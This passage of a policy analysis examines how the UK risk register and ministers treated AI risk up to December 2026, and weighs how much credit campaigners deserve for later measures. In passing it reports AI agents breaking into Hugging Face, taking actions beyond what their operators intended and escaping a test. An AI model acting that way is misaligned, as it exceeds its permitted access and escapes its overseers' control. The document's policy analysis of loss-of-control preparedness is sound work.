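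The older entries probably don't include a loss-of-control scenario either. When Iqbal Mohamed asked in February 2026 for such scenarios in the next edition, Dan Jarvis pointed him to the chronic risks. He probably wouldn't have done that if the register already had one.

This is not confirmation, because the guide and the announcement do not list all 95 risks, and officials could have rewritten an existing entry to include an AI failure without announcing it. Officials also keep some sensitive matters out of the public version. The evidence supports only the conclusion that they announced no scored AI scenario in July 2026 and continued to class AI as a chronic risk.

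Some of the new entries may still owe something to AI. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI, while the guide traces the entry on water to reported attacks on the sector. Both explanations can be true. Muncaster reports that attacks on data centres, water and police systems all have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. Because the entries are new, there are no earlier scores to compare these with, so nobody outside government can tell whether AI raised them.

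The entry on data infrastructure describes a sophisticated attack on one or more data centres that several companies share. Recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years. Preparing for that would also partly prepare a local planner for a runaway AI system that caused similar damage, though the plan would assume an attacker with a purpose.

### Darren Jones's complaint and his own edition

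In 2023, when Labour was in opposition, Darren Jones complained that AI was "barely mentioned" in the register. In 2026, as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, he presented a new edition to Parliament with his Annual Resilience Statement. The Cabinet Office mentioned AI near the top of its announcement, reporting that Jones had told MPs that the speed of climate change and of AI's evolution demanded attention.

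Jones had improved matters by the standard of his own complaint, because officials now mentioned AI prominently. But the number of mentions was never a good measure, since a mention doesn't require any department to act. Jones said AI offered "new ways for criminals to carry out cyber-attacks against us", as well as huge opportunities. That describes a danger from people using AI, which the cyber entries already cover, rather than from a system that nobody is directing.

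It would be unfair to attribute this entirely to a change of heart in office. Unlike an opposition MP making a complaint, a minister who wants an entry needs a department to write a scenario and a panel to accept it. The timing was also unlucky, because Jones presented the register on 14 July, two days before the best precedent so far became public. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents on 16 July.

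Still, Jones ran the department that coordinates the register, and by then the science department had loss-of-control scenarios that his officials could have asked to see. If they considered using the scenarios and decided against it, they have not explained why.

### Faster movement outside the register

By July 2026 the government had at least two sets of AI scenarios, neither of them in the register. The science department had its own, and the Government Office for Science had published a set of five for testing policy, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026). The office offered them as a way to explore plausible futures and make policy more robust. That is a sensible use, similar to the Canadian workshop of 2025, but testing a strategy against a possible future does not oblige a policy team to plan for an emergency.

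On 20 July, six days after the new edition came out, Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which owned the AI risk register, and divided its work among three other parts of government. Four days later he appointed Lord Vallance, who had just stepped down as science minister, to chair an AI Taskforce that reports to the Prime Minister. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), a consultancy's account, says the taskforce also took over the AI Security Institute (AISI).

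A body that reports to the Prime Minister could help with a risk that cuts across departments, because it can settle arguments about who is responsible. It could also leave no department responsible for the emergency side, because the register depends on lead government departments and a taskforce may last only as long as the Prime Minister who created it.

Ministers' language also changed over the summer. On 7 September Narayan told the Commons about several cases in which AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". The incidents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself, which makes it harder to blame them on the carelessness of a few companies. Narayan (2026) explained in *Artificial intelligence update* that in each case people set the task, then left the agent to work for hours or days and decide alone how to do it.

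He also cited tests, published by AISI in May, which found that the length of cyber task the most advanced models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well above that trend. At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year and about 28-fold in the two years over which officials score the likelihood of a malicious act. The trend may not hold for that long, and task length does not translate directly into damage. But a likelihood score based on what models could do when officials set it would go out of date much faster than one for flooding, and officials update the register only at intervals they consider appropriate.

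### The measures of 12 October 2026

Five weeks later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out how ministers would respond. The part closest to delivery was defence against ordinary cyber attacks. Officials would extend two pilots that had used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. AISI had also begun evaluating the newest models, after working with developers and the American government.

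The other measures come much closer to what campaigners had wanted:

- The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.
- Officials will look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.
- Ministers will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so that essential services such as hospitals and utilities have better protection against AI risks, including loss of control.
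- The government will support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

Officials also said that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise and capabilities.

This is hard to reconcile with the official classification of AI as a chronic risk, because a fast-moving major incident is an acute one. The announcement also provides the argument needed to justify a new entry, that existing plans would not be enough. A department proposing an AI scenario could now quote the Cabinet Office in support.

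An official could reply that AI can be both, with its gradual effects covered in the CRA and its sudden failures under the cyber entries. That would be consistent if the cyber entries described failures without an attacker, but the ones added in July describe deliberate attacks. The entry on digital resilience failure involves no attacker and might fit better, although it is based on an IT outage that people could fix without the software resisting them.

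The commitments are also tentative. Officials would "explore", "look at" and "consider" most of the new protections, and left the details for later discussion with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. In December, *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026), from the Institute for Government think tank, was still setting out preparations for Burnham's ministers to make.

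Other public bodies had also begun to issue warnings about AI. The National Cyber Security Centre said in November that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably best equipped to carry one out, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The register also uses a two-year window for malicious acts, but the centre gave no probability, so its warning could fit a score of 3 or 5. The Bank of England flagged risks from the most advanced models the same month.

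### Requests and results

The next table compares the main requests from advocates, committees and MPs with what the government had done by December 2026. It includes changes to the risk assessment as a whole where they would affect an AI scenario.

| Who asked | Request | Official result and date | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords risk committee, 2021, and Cambridge researchers, 2022 | Look further ahead than two years | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for malicious acts, August 2023 | Partly |
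| Lords risk committee, 2021 | Be more open about the NSRA | A register based directly on it, August 2023 | Largely |
| Lords risk committee, 2021 | Stop neglecting chronic risks | The CRA, outside emergency planning, July 2025 | Partly |
| *Future Proof* and Lords risk committee, 2021 | A chief risk officer for government | No such post | No |
| *Future Proof*, 2021 | An independent institute to audit extreme risks | No such body | No |
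| *Future Proof*, 2021 | Capacity in government to track AI | The AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Yes |
| Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024 | A published register of AI risks | An unpublished one in DSIT, confirmed February 2026 | Partly |
| Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024 | Mandatory safety tests for high-risk models | No commitment to an AI bill, November 2026 | No |
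| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), 2024 | A national system for reporting AI incidents | Officials began to examine reporting, October 2026 | Not yet |
| CLTR, 2025 | Legal powers for an AI emergency | Ministers began to explore changes to a bill, October 2026 | Not yet |
| Mohamed, February 2026 | Loss-of-control scenarios in the next register | None announced, July 2026 | Apparently not |

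Ministers agreed most readily to steps that departments could take by themselves, such as publishing more, changing a time window or hiring people to test models. They created no posts or bodies with authority over other departments and passed no law that binds AI companies. The nearest thing to a chief risk officer is the group of five new Chief Resilience Officers that the Cabinet Office counted among its achievements in 2026, but they belong to a trial programme for local resilience forums and have no say over the NSRA.

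If campaigners could have had only one of these results, they would probably have chosen the testing institute, because nobody can write a credible AI scenario without knowing what the models can do. The institute has also given ministers their most alarming evidence. But it has no duty to plan for the emergencies it warns about, and most of the requests that would have created such a duty failed.

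Campaigners were also slow to ask for an entry. *Future Proof* did not propose one in 2021, and Mohamed asked his question less than five months before the 2026 edition, when officials had probably done much of the work. The absence of an AI scenario is therefore weak evidence that the five-year campaign failed.

### Who or what deserves the credit

A request that came before a change may have caused it, but many requests come before any change, and some will match it by chance. Two further checks are whether officials said what persuaded them and whether other events explain the change just as well. None of these checks is conclusive. Officials can borrow an idea without crediting its source, and they can thank a committee out of courtesy for something they had already decided to do.

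The strongest case for outside influence is the 2023 reforms to the method. Peers had already asked for a longer time window and more openness, and officials credited both the Lords inquiry and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Covid-19 may also explain the reforms. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in the register's foreword that it reflected a "more sophisticated understanding of the risk landscape" after events such as the pandemic. Most likely, the pandemic made officials willing to change the method, and the peers and engineers influenced how they did it.

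It is less clear who deserves credit for the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA). The peers had asked first, but officials cited the Integrated Review Refresh, though they may have had the Lords report in mind. Officials also assessed slow-moving dangers separately from sudden ones, while the peers had wanted them assessed together. A think tank or committee that claimed the CRA as a success would have to accept some responsibility for the arrangement that has kept AI out of emergency planning.

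Advocates have a weak claim to credit for the 2023 decision to call AI a chronic risk. They had been urging officials to pay attention to AI since 2021, but none of the main documents asked for that label. ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation the winter before, and ministers had announced the summit in June, two months before the register came out. Either would have made it embarrassing to leave AI out of the register.

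#### The Covid-19 Inquiry

The effects of the pandemic are easily confused with those of the inquiry. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report in July 2024, so that report cannot explain the 2023 register or the promise of a chronic risks process, though it could have influenced everything later. Its recommendations included replacing the single worst case with a wider range of scenarios, using red teams regularly and creating an independent statutory body on preparedness. *Future Proof* had asked for a red team and an independent institute three years earlier.

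Officials cite the Covid-19 inquiry when they explain later reforms. The Cabinet Office said in 2026 that, in line with the inquiry's recommendations, it had run the country's largest pandemic exercise and strengthened its own leadership in emergencies that affect the whole system. *Future Proof* had called for stronger central oversight before the inquiry did, but ministers were much more plausibly responding to the inquiry, which had taken evidence in public about a disaster that killed more than 200,000 people.

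The inquiry's effect on AI is indirect. A Cabinet Office with more authority over large emergencies is better placed to deal with one that starts in a software company and spreads to hospitals. But the reforms the inquiry inspired were mostly about pandemics, and officials did not have to decide anything about AI to make them.

#### The testing institute

*Future Proof* asked in 2021 for £600,000 a year for a small team to track progress in AI. Britain's AISI has an estimated budget of about $80 million a year, around a hundred times that amount. The estimate is based on an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which said that AISI's American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

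The gap suggests that something other than the request determined the outcome. The government set up the institute around the Bletchley Park summit, after a year of rapid progress in chatbots, when Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. The advocates may still have mattered. Think tanks and university centres had spent years training people who understood the subject, so there were candidates to staff the institute when ministers suddenly wanted one. Jade Leung, one of the contributors on AI to *Future Proof*, later became the institute's chief technology officer. Training such people was probably the advocates' most important contribution, but it does not show up in a comparison of requests with register entries.

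#### The AI risk register and the new entry on elections

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked for a published AI risk register before ministers confirmed that DSIT had an unpublished one, but work on that register may already have begun. Ministers had promised in March 2023 to set up a central team to support regulators, and the register may have grown out of that.

Jarvis's assurance to Mohamed that officials keep every risk under review is also weak evidence that anyone had reviewed the case for an AI entry. Abena Oppong-Asare, another Cabinet Office minister, had used almost exactly the same words in November 2024 when asked about the timing of the next edition and whether Parliament could contribute to it (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2024).

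The 2026 entry on interference in democracy has a scenario that includes attacks on election infrastructure, leaks of hacked information and a deteriorating online information space, according to Muncaster. It resembles the election scenario that the same Lords committee sketched in 2024, but peers had not asked for a register entry. The Cabinet Office presented the addition together with new limits on overseas donations, which suggests a wider concern about foreign interference.

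#### The October measures

CLTR has its strongest claim to influence on incident reporting and emergency powers, because it raised both before the government took them up. Its influence is the best explanation for why the government chose near misses and emergency response, which were far from the main concerns of most AI policy debates when CLTR raised them.

The timing suggests that recent incidents did more than CLTR's report on emergencies to prompt the decision to act. The October announcement came more than a year after that report but less than three months after Hugging Face's disclosure. Narayan's September statement gave the new models and the summer's incidents as the reasons for acting. Burnham did much the same in November, when he told MPs that AI systems building better ones without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", as WSOC-TV reported. He also cited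 the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, although International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) noted that investigators had not established who was responsible.

Parliament may have affected the exact date. Ministers announced the measures the day before Liam Byrne's committee questioned AISI and senior officials, and may have wanted something to show the committee. The timing could also be a coincidence.

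Incident reporting is also an obvious idea. Aviation has relied on it for decades, and an official who had just read about AI agents escaping from a test might have thought of it without a think tank's help. Ministers have not yet published the rules, but CLTR's claim would be much stronger if the rules contained details that only CLTR had proposed, such as a specific reporting threshold or emergency power.

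Like any think tank that depends on donors, CLTR has good reason to present its influence generously, so its own account cannot settle how much influence it had. On this evidence, it can fairly say that it had worked out a response to AI emergencies before ministers wanted one, and that ministers later chose similar subjects. The evidence does not show that its reports caused the October measures or that it changed the register's treatment of AI. The departments could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the names of those they consulted on the 2026 register and the October measures, and any AI scenarios they considered and rejected.
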